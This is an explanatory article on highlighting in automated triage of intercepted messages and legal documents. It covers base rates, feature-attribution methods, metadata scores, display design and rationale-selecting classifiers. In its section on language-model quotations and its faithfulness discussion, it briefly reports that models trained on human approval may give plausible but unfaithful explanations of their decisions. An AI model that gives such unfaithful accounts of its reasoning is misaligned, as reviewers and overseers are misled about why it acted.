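# Evidence highlighting in automated triage of documents and intercepted messages

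## What does a triage system do, and what does it highlight?

Automated triage uses software to sort a large collection of documents or messages so that people read the items most likely to matter first, or read only those. Intelligence agencies use it on intercepts, which are messages, calls and other communications obtained by surveillance. Law firms use it on the email and files that a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over, and human rights investigators have used it on perpetrators' phones. Most systems contain a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score each item's relevance to a subject. If the score is high enough, the system flags the item for a human reviewer.

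Many systems also mark something on the reviewer's screen as the evidence for the flag. This mark, called a highlight, may be on a word, a passage or a piece of metadata (data about a message other than its content, such as its sender, time or route). A highlight can save the reviewer from searching a long item. It can also look like an explanation of why the software flagged the item, but even a highlight that saves searching may explain the flag poorly.

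In an invented example, an intercepted message reads, "The pumps ship Friday. Change the papers to say farm equipment." A classifier scores it 0.90 for export-control evasion, the offence of sending restricted goods abroad without the required licence. The threshold for a flag is 0.80, so a reviewer gets the message. The sender may be disguising industrial pumps as farm machinery, or may be a clerk correcting a form that misdescribed some irrigation pumps.

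### From collection to decision

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the US Defense Department, calls these tools "information prioritization" systems. It describes them as sitting between an analyst and far more material than the analyst could review.

The process starts with collection, which determines what the system can find and how rare relevant items will be. American surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act starts from a particular foreign target's phone number or email address. Executive Order 12333 also allows agencies to collect in bulk, without a target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of SOMALGET, a programme under which the National Security Agency (NSA) recorded virtually every mobile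 call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Relevant items presumably make up a much smaller share of such a collection than of one suspect's mailbox.

Before a text classifier can run, other software transcribes calls, extracts text from scanned pages and often translates the result. Mistakes made at this stage carry over into every later step. The classifier then turns the text, and often the metadata, into numbers and combines them into a score, sometimes with just a weighted sum.

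The system flags an item when its score passes an adjustable threshold. In an example from Ish and colleagues, a spam filter gives a crude phishing email a score of 0.99 and a sophisticated one 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, but a threshold of 0.6 misses the sophisticated one, which the recipient has more reason to worry about. Some systems have no threshold and instead sort the items by score, and the reviewer reads down the list until time runs out. In practice, the two designs can produce much the same result. In Ish and colleagues' mathematical model, the best threshold under most conditions flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

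The system then displays the item, perhaps its score, and any highlights. Sometimes it displays a substitute for the item. IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called MATERIAL for systems that answer an English query with foreign-language documents and an English summary of each, including its relevance to the query. Ish and colleagues point out that a user who cannot read the original language may have only the summary to go on. A bad highlight on a readable message wastes some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can correct it by reading the rest of the message, which isn't possible when they can't read the original.

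In the last step, a person accepts or dismisses the flag. If the system keeps learning after deployment, that decision may also become a training example. If it does, accepting a bad flag makes similar bad flags more likely. There is also a gap between what the classifier predicts and what people ultimately want. Ish and colleagues note that designers will almost certainly train such a system on a proxy, such as how useful analysts thought an item was, because nobody can measure an item's effect on national security.

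### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are relevant. The base rate, the share of messages that are relevant, is 0.1%. A classifier with a recall of 90% flags 90% of the relevant messages, or 900. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,000 irrelevant messages, or 9,990. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are relevant, is therefore 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%.

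Reading the flagged messages at one minute each takes about 181 hours, a little over a month of full-time work. Reading the whole collection would take more than eight years, so the system saves years of work, but eleven of every twelve flagged messages are false alarms. Every row of the table below uses the same classifier, and only the number of relevant messages changes.

| Relevant messages per million | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reading time |
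|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 181 hours |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 315 hours |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 1,650 hours |

The classifier in the first row labels 989,910 of the million messages correctly, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as 99% accurate. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Ish and colleagues warn against using accuracy when the important class is rare, because the many messages correctly left unflagged can hide poor performance on the cases that matter.

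A false flag wastes a known amount of reading time, but Ish and colleagues found it hard to defend any figure for the harm caused by a missed item. Their model instead estimates how much an analyst will still have missed after a given amount of review. In the example above, the system misses 100 relevant messages, and highlighting cannot help with those because no reviewer sees them.

If the software marks evidence on every flagged message, 9,990 of the 10,890 sets of marks fall on irrelevant messages. If the pumps message came from this collection, its score of 0.90 would not by itself mean a 90% chance of evasion. On average, a flagged message has an 8.3% chance of being relevant. The chance is presumably higher for messages well above the threshold, but someone would have to check a sample of high-scoring messages to learn how much higher.

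### Four things that look alike on screen

Yellow shading on the words "farm equipment" could come from at least four different processes.

The oldest kind of highlight is the search-term hit. An analyst supplies a list of words and the software marks each one wherever it occurs. If the list also decides which messages the analyst sees, the highlights fully explain why a message was selected. But a search for "pumps" will also return messages from plumbers, and will miss a smuggler who writes "the units". *Extending Word Highlighting in Multiparticipant Chat*, by Uthus and Aha at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tries to reduce this dependence on the list. Its algorithm builds a graph of relations between words to find more words worth highlighting, so that people can spot messages of interest in a busy chat room. They developed it on technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system,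 which is quite different from intercepted messages. Language models don't depend on exact words. Just Security observes that a model asked who is organising a protest can identify someone who never wrote "protest". The software then has no matching word to mark, so the highlight has to be produced another way.

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to a model's output, according to a given method. Two methods can give different scores for the same flag on the same message. The display turns the scores into shading, darker for larger contributions. Features that are not words, such as the sender's address or the hour of sending, can also have scores if the classifier received them as input, but a display that shades only the text will not show those scores.

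An extractive rationale is a passage taken verbatim from the input and offered as the reason for a decision. For the pumps message, it would probably be the second sentence. Much of the research on such passages uses *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the snippets that support each label. A reader cannot tell from the passage alone whether the system chose it first and classified only from it, or classified the whole message and picked out the passage afterwards.

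Finally, a reviewer or an agency can ask a language model whether a message is relevant and have it quote the words that justify the answer. The model might quote the same second sentence exactly, but it generates the quotation as it generates any other text. Simple software can catch invented evidence by checking that the quoted words occur in the message, but this check doesn't show whether those words influenced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human approval may work against honest self-explanation, because people approve of explanations that sound right.

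### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the research depends on a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A highlight is therefore faithful to the degree that it marks what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is much easier to measure, because researchers can compare a model's highlights with those that people drew on the same text, or ask people what they think of them. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process in this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes the tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and says that measuring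 faithfulness is still an open problem.

If most of the evasion messages in the training data passed through one mail server, and the pumps message did too, the classifier might have reached 0.90 largely because of the server. A highlight on "Change the papers to say farm equipment" would then be very plausible but mostly unfaithful. A highlight on the server's name would be faithful. Most reviewers would think it was a malfunction, but it is the highlight that would let them discover that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

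A reviewer has good reasons to want highlights that are both plausible and faithful. Someone with 181 hours of reading ahead wants to find the sentence about the papers at once, because a person has to judge that sentence whether or not the classifier relied on it. A plausible highlight helps by marking where it is. The reviewer needs a faithful highlight to decide how far to trust the flag, to report a fault to the people who maintain the classifier, or to explain to a superior why the system picked this message out of a million.

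Highlights become dangerous when a reviewer mistakes them for an explanation of the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case here. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the user wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded to accept it. That seems too strong for a reviewer who uses the highlight as a starting point and then reads the whole message, but the concern is serious when base rates are low. A system tuned to produce convincing highlights will also produce them for false flags, and in the example there are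 eleven false flags for every true one.

### What is public about agencies' use

Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about their highlighting tools. Their public statements concern triage in general, and much of what they say describes plans. In September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that the agency was looking at how to use AI to "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He described what analysts would probably do in the near future, not a tool already in use. A month earlier Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, had said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, ExecutiveGov reported. Neither official explained what the human would see while checking. The ACLU (2024), the American civil liberties organisation, had already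 requested NSA records on AI, complaining that the public knew little about how the agency's use of it affects Americans.

The firmest official statement comes from Horsley (2026), New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who has access to classified material. His report, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that the two agencies had used AI for work such as triaging large or unstructured data for further human analysis, and that neither had relied on AI outputs for decisions. His public summary omits technical details, as the law requires.

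*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in November 2026, is the fullest account for the United Kingdom. British freedom-of-information law does not cover the intelligence agencies, so the group worked from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. Some of its findings are documented. The heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks including finding key information "in a sea of data", and in 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years. The director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, said in her 2026 annual lecture that it was using frontier AI to "find needles in haystacks faster than ever", as Professional Security reported. Other findings are inferences, and Privacy International acknowledges that it relies on assumptions.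 It writes that the agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movement and identify targets, based partly on what police forces and foreign agencies do and on what the available tools can do. These inferences may well be right, but they are poor evidence about any particular system.

A much more detailed public description of message triage comes from a nonprofit, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which does statistical work for human rights investigations. HRDAG's *Indexing selectors from a collection of chat messages* explains how the group helped analysts search about 360,000 Spanish-language messages from the phones of people who had committed a serious crime. The analysts had defined some 40 themes, such as "refers to violence", and had read about 33,000 messages, of which 91% matched no theme. HRDAG trained a classifier on these labels and measured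 how often it scored a random relevant message above a random irrelevant one. On labelled messages held back from training, it did so more than 90% of the time for most themes. But the analysts had not chosen their 33,000 messages at random, so HRDAG asked them to label just under 1,100 more, selected across the range of scores. The figure fell to between 77% and 87%, depending on the theme.

The analysts received a sortable spreadsheet with a row for each message and a column of probabilities for each theme. HRDAG mentions no highlighting, and accurate highlighting would have been difficult. Because there were so few relevant examples, HRDAG had reduced the words to a handful of topics and the participants to cliques, and it found little meaning in either. The classifier used these groupings, along with details such as message length and time of sending. Highlighting words in a message would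 not have shown the analysts how far its score depended on who was talking.

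## How are highlights computed from a trained classifier?

Suppose the classifier that flagged the pumps message is a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. These are its weights for that message:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value (intercept) | −3.0 |
| "change the papers" | +2.4 |
| Sender's domain | +1.5 |
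| "pumps" | +1.1 |
| "ship" | +0.6 |
| "farm" | −0.4 |
| Sum | 2.2 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns a sum s into a probability, so a sum of 2.2 becomes 0.90. The contributions in the table are already attribution scores, so no estimation is needed.

Without the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so no reviewer would have seen the message. Removing only "change the papers" lowers the probability to 0.45, and removing only "pumps" lowers it to 0.75. The flag therefore needed all three features, but a display that shades only the message text would show the reviewer two of them.

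Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it. They contain no list of how much each word contributed to a classification, so software has to construct one.

### Numbers from inside the network

Many networks contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each word and combine the words according to those weights. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a classifier with one such layer for the words in each sentence and another for the sentences in the document. For each word t, their network computes a vector hₜ, which represents the word in its context, and from that a vector uₜ. It compares uₜ with a learned vector u, which is the same for every word, and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

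αₜ = exp(uₜ · u) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · u)

The weighted sum of the hₜ then represents the sentence. The weights require no extra computation because the classifier already produces them. A word's weight also depends on its context. In restaurant reviews, the weight on "good" was mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating.

Attention weights have limits as highlights. They are never negative, so they cannot show that "farm" counted against the flag. Each weight also applies to hₜ, which already contains information from neighbouring words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that a word can also affect the output by routes that bypass attention. Researchers still dispute how much the weights explain.

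Software can also score words using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The software multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for the word. One backward pass through the network scores the whole message, and for a linear model the scores equal the contributions in the table.

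The gradient method fails where the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature. Similarly, when a classifier is already almost certain about a message, the method may give low scores to the strongest evidence.

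Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and the software moves from the baseline to the real input x in small steps. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the message. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of this figure, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

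The main weakness is that the scores depend on the baseline and the path. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero, though they acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any valid text. They chose a straight path partly because it gives equal credit to features that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and derive the method from other sets of axioms. Other paths also satisfy completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, so a correct total doesn't determine how to divide it among the words.

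### Rerunning the classifier on altered messages

The most direct method is to delete a word, run the classifier again and record how far the output falls:

score of w = f(x) − f(x without w)

This is leave-one-out removal. It takes one run on the full text and one for each deleted word, so the 11-word pumps message takes 12 runs and a 1,000-word email takes 1,001. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a version of it to film reviews, measuring how each deletion changed the likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores. For example, deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the classifier more confident of the correct label. Such scores can help developers find errors. When a triage system flags a message, it has only its own prediction and no known correct label, so a negative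 score means that the word counted against the flag, not that it misled the classifier.

Leave-one-out removal works badly when a message repeats itself. If the smuggler had also written "alter the documents", deleting either phrase alone might change the classifier's output very little, so both could get scores near zero.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deals with this partly by deleting many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software makes thousands of copies of the message, each with random words missing, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a small linear model g to the results by minimising

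Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z. Here f(z) is the classifier's output, and the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is smaller for copies at a greater distance D from the original message x. The user sets σ, which controls how fast the weight falls, and K, the largest number of words that g may use. The weights in g become the scores.

LIME doesn't use the classifier's internals, so an agency could apply it to a vendor's closed product. With 5,000 copies, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest, a classifier that in this case combined 1,000 decision trees. Its main weakness is that a straight-line approximation may be poor even close to the message. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the user the result, which seems an easy improvement for any display that uses LIME.

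Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To apply them to a classifier, imagine revealing the features one at a time and recording how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With M features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

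where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the classifier has only those features.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only this formula gives additive scores with three properties: the scores and a base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features.

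The exact calculation uses every subset of the features, which means 2,048 subsets for the 11-word pumps message and over a billion for a 30-word message. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result approximates the Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews this and other approximations, including faster ones for particular types of model.

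Another difficulty, besides speed, is defining v(S), because most classifiers cannot accept an input with arbitrary parts missing. Filling the gaps with baseline values can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the scores.

### What would reverse the flag?

A reviewer may not need a number for every word. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the classification, provided that removing only some of them would not. Their main example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off adult websites. One page lost its "adult" label only after they removed six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Those two words are plausible evidence because adult sites often open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age.

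Trying every combination of words takes too long for all but very short documents. Martens and Provost's algorithm starts by deleting each word on its own and records any deletion that reverses the decision as an explanation. It then takes the unsuccessful deletion that lowered the score most, tries deleting each remaining word along with it, and repeats this with the best combination so far. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. The first explanation it finds is as small as possible if the model is linear, but a smaller one may exist for other models.

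In a test on 25,706 web pages, the method's explanations typically contained about a dozen words. A general list of the model's most important words had to contain more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages, which is a good reason to compute highlights separately for each document.

In its first pass on the pumps message, the algorithm would find three explanations: "change the papers", "pumps" and the sender's domain. Removing any one of them would cancel the flag. If the agency lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, the algorithm would instead find "change the papers" as one explanation and the combination of "pumps" and the sender's domain as another. The highlights would change even though the message and model stayed the same, because this method explains why the score passed a particular threshold. That suits a reviewer who wants to know why the message arrived. But when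 a score is barely over the threshold, a trivial word can qualify as an explanation, and a display that shows only one of several explanations omits other things the flag depended on.

Mask optimisation looks for passages instead of separate words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word a value λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, and a value of 0 replaces it with padding, the meaningless filler that networks learn to ignore. Values in between blend the two. The software repeatedly adjusts the values to minimise

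−L(kept text) + L(removed text) + size penalty + smoothness penalty

where L measures how strongly the classifier assigns a text to the predicted class. The kept text should be enough to support the prediction, and the removed text should not support it. The penalties favour short passages and similar values for neighbouring words.

Brinner and Zarrieß compared their mask optimisation method with others on film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT, an older language model. Their method's highlights matched human annotations best, with a word-level F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.473, against 0.436 for LIME and 0.428 for Shapley values. Shapley values did better than mask optimisation when the highest-scoring words were removed, lowering the predicted probability by 0.73 rather than 0.52, averaged over a range of cut-offs. Dropping the smoothness penalty from mask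 optimisation reduced agreement with the passages that people had marked from 0.163 to 0.091, but slightly improved the result of the removal test. The penalty seems to bring the highlights closer to human annotations without making them a better guide to which words the classifier depends on.

The method is also slow, taking up to two or three minutes per text. If messages took that long, computing a highlight would take longer than the minute a reviewer needs to read the message. An agency could compute the highlights in advance, but at that rate one machine would need 363 to 545 hours for the 10,890 flags in the earlier example.

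### Where the methods disagree

Leave-one-out removal and Shapley values give the same result for the linear model if both treat a missing feature as zero and are applied to the sum rather than the probability. They differ when words interact. Suppose a network adds 2.4 to the sum only when "change" and "papers" both occur. Deleting either word lowers the sum by 2.4, so leave-one-out removal assigns 2.4 to each word, which totals twice the actual effect. Shapley values average each word's contribution over all the orders in which the words can be added. Whichever word is added second adds the full 2.4, and each word is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1.2.

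Now suppose that either word alone is enough to add the full 2.4. Deleting just one changes nothing, so leave-one-out removal gives both words zero, while Shapley values again give each 1.2. The table also compares other methods, assuming that the network multiplies the two features to represent their interaction and that LIME is fitted to all four combinations of the words.

| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough |
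|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 2.4 each | 0 each |
| Gradient times input | 2.4 each | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 each | 1.2 each |
| Shapley values | 1.2 each | 1.2 each |
| LIME | 1.2 to 2.4 each, depending on σ | 0 to 1.2 each, depending on σ |
| Smallest removal set | either word alone | both words together |

Each of these results is correct for what its method measures. Leave-one-out removal measures how the classifier's output would change without one word, and Shapley values divide the credit for the output among the words. The zeros are probably the most harmful result for a reviewer, because the display would leave the most incriminating phrase unmarked.

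Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

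Such differences are common in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An agency buying a highlighting tool could reasonably ask the vendor for the information on that checklist.

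### Metadata

In the best-known example of a classifier relying on metadata, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a collection of old internet newsgroups. It was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the post headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

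*LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, works through a similar case. The classifier gave one document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME scored the header terms "Host" at 0.14 and "NNTP" at 0.12. Removing both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from the sum of their scores.

LIME found these clues because the headers were part of the text. If an intercept system stores the sender, route and time in separate fields, a tool that deletes only words will never test them. The software therefore has to score every input, including those outside the text. Martens and Provost's definition allows this, since they count metadata terms as "words", but they acknowledge that the method is limited when people cannot understand the terms.

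**Groups of features.** A message may have dozens of metadata fields, and a reviewer may only want to know how much the content mattered compared with everything else. In the linear model, the words contribute 3.7 in total and the sender's domain 1.5. When features interact, the result depends on whether the software groups them before or after computing Shapley values. Suppose a network adds 2.4 only if "change", "papers" and the sender's domain all occur. If the software groups them afterward, each feature gets 0.8, so the text gets 1.6 and the metadata 0.8. If it first combines the text into one feature and the metadata into another, each gets 1.2. Grouping first seems better for comparing content with metadata, because a group's share then does not depend on how many features it contains.

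**Correlated features.** Suppose the classifier gives the sender's domain a weight of 1.5 and ignores the mail server, but all mail from this domain passes through one server that carries no other mail. One way to compute Shapley values is to replace missing features with values drawn independently from other messages. The domain then gets nearly 1.5, if it is rare in the collection, and the server gets zero. Another way is to average only over messages that share the known features. Knowing the server then reveals the domain, so each gets about 0.75. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The first method is better for finding faults in the classifier, because the second gives credit to a feature the classifier ignores. However, the first method tests the classifier on impossible messages, such as one from this domain that went through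 a different server.

A feature's score depends on the baseline it is compared with. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value. If the sender's domain has a weight of 1.5 and 1% of the collection comes from it, its score is 1.5 × 0.99, or about 1.49. If investigators have seized a company's mail and 90% of it comes from that domain, the score is only 0.15. A display that hides small scores would then hide the domain, even though the message would still fall below the threshold without it. Setting a field to zero is no safer as a general rule, because zero may be a meaningful value, such as midnight for the hour of sending.

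A metadata score needs its own place on the screen. The simplest design is probably a short list of bars beside the message, on the same scale as the shading, with an entry such as "sender's domain: +1.5". The software could add one sentence below the list: "Without the sender's domain, this message would have scored 0.67 and would not have been flagged." A reviewer can understand that without knowing what Shapley values are. Features without a plain meaning, such as the topics and cliques in HRDAG's classifier, are harder to display. The software could list the people in a clique, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a bar labelled "topic 7".

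### From scores to a highlight

A designer can produce very different highlights from the same scores, for example by changing how many words to mark. If the display marks the top three text features of the pumps message, it includes "ship", although the message would still have scored 0.83 without that word. If it marks only the top one, it leaves out "pumps", without which the message would not have been flagged.

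Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested a cut-off that adapts to each text. It marks a word if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and above the sentence average. They compared six attribution methods on sentence pairs in which people had marked an average of four words. The adaptive cut-off marked an average of 4.5 words with a form of Shapley values and 7.3 with integrated gradients. It made integrated gradients agree more with the other methods, but did not improve on a fixed cut-off above five words. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a cut-off that allows many words can inflate agreement between methods by including unimportant ones. The choice of cut-off therefore accounts for some of the agreement and disagreement between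 methods.

The colour scale also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues used red for words that supported a prediction, blue for words that counted against it and grey for neutral ones. A single-colour display would leave out "farm", the only evidence in the pumps message for an innocent reading. Many tools also give the darkest shade to the highest score within each message, so a weak clue in a doubtful message looks as strong as "change the papers" does here. A fixed scale for all messages would avoid this, but it would leave some messages with hardly any visible shading.

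Readers' judgments of a word's importance depend on more than its shade. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with random shading and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The shade had the largest effect on the answers, but word length, sentence length and the word's emotional tone also affected them. Some participants treated a very pale shade as different in kind from no shade, although the scores differed only slightly. Using bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of word length. These were laypeople judging short reviews, and trained analysts may do better, but the effect of word length also appeared in a German fact-checking task and with real integrated-gradients scores. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Neighboring Words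 Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, that shading on neighbouring words also changed how important a word seemed, and they questioned whether displays should continue to shade single words.

Shading whole sentences avoids that problem but requires a rule for combining word scores. In the pumps message, the first sentence has a total of 1.7 and the second a total of 2.0, so a display that uses totals shades the second sentence slightly darker. Averaging per word reverses the order, giving 0.43 and 0.29, because the first sentence has four words and the second has seven. The darker shading then draws the reviewer to the shipment of pumps instead of the instruction to change the papers. Yang and colleagues multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that an important word in an unimportant sentence stayed visible.

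## Can a classifier be made to decide only from the passages it shows?

The methods described so far explain a classifier that has already processed the whole message. A designer can instead build the highlight into the classifier, so that one part of the program selects some text and another classifies the message from that text alone. For the pumps message, the first part might select "Change the papers", and the second would compute a score from those three words. Nobody would then have to estimate which words mattered, so researchers often call such highlights faithful by construction. That is true of the second part, but the first part still has access to the whole message.

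### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set out the basic design, which has two neural networks. The selector gives each word a probability and keeps or drops it accordingly, and the predictor receives only the words kept. Nobody has to mark evidence for the training data. The networks learn together from ordinary labels by minimising a cost, which for a single score is

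(score − label)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises every word kept, and the third penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which discourages scattered selections. Suppose λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02. Keeping "Change the papers" costs 0.03 for three words and 0.04 for two switches, or 0.07 in total. Keeping "pumps", "papers" and "farm" also costs 0.03 for the words, but the six switches bring the total to 0.15.

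Training is hard because a word is either in or out. Gradient methods need a small change in the network to produce a small change in the cost, but a small change in the selector usually leaves the selection exactly as it was, until at some point a word suddenly drops out. Averaging the cost over every possible selection would solve this, but a 145-word review, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, has more than 10⁴³ of them. They therefore sampled a few selections for each text and adjusted the selector using the average of

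cost(z) × ∇ log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of selection z and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. Moving against this average makes costly selections less likely. The estimate is noisy, because the cost of a selection doesn't reveal which of its words were at fault. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, report that later researchers found the training unstable, with results that varied widely. Some designs avoid sampling whole selections by using a smooth approximation of the choice during training, and others train the selector and predictor separately.

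Lei and colleagues tested their design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Of the words it kept for appearance, 96% came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for a simpler linear classifier. For palate the figures were 80%, 65% and 25%. Beers with high marks for one quality tend to have high marks for the others, so the researchers first cut 1.5 million reviews to between 80,000 and 90,000 per quality, choosing ones in which the ratings were less correlated. The results depended on this selection, and an agency with a few thousand labelled messages would have too few left after a similar cut.

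### Long documents and the strongest passage

Multiple-instance learning applies a similar idea to long documents. The software cuts a document into passages, scores each one and gives the document the highest passage score. It needs labels only for whole documents, because it assumes that a relevant document has at least one relevant passage and an irrelevant document has none. The display can then show the reviewer the passage that set the score.

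*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a recent version, developed at the research institute SRI International with partial funding from IARPA. It usually cuts the text into windows of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 200 English words. Each window starts 64 tokens after the start of the previous one, so neighbouring windows share three-quarters of their text. A language model turns each window into numbers, from which a selector computes a score for every class. In the main version, the document's score for a class is the highest score that any window received for that class. To save memory during training, the software first scores all the windows without storing what it needs for learning, then reruns only the highest-scoring ones and learns from those.

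The researchers tested it on seven datasets, in which the longest item was a collection of tweets with 882,343 tokens. It set new records on three of them:

| Task | MIL-BERT | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news sources (average error, lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Trigger warnings for stories (macro-F1) | 0.37 | 0.352 |
| Gender of celebrities from their tweets (macro-F1) | 0.783 | 0.726 |
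| Occupation of celebrities (macro-F1) | 0.549 | 0.515 |
| Age of celebrities (macro-F1) | 0.571 | 0.618 |
| Fame of celebrities (macro-F1) | 0.43 | 0.551 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. MIL-BERT came first on only one of four standard collections of long documents. Cadigan and colleagues think it did worse on age and fame because no single excerpt reveals them. The same problem would arise with a smuggler who mentions the pumps on Monday and the papers on Thursday, if neither passage is suspicious without the other.

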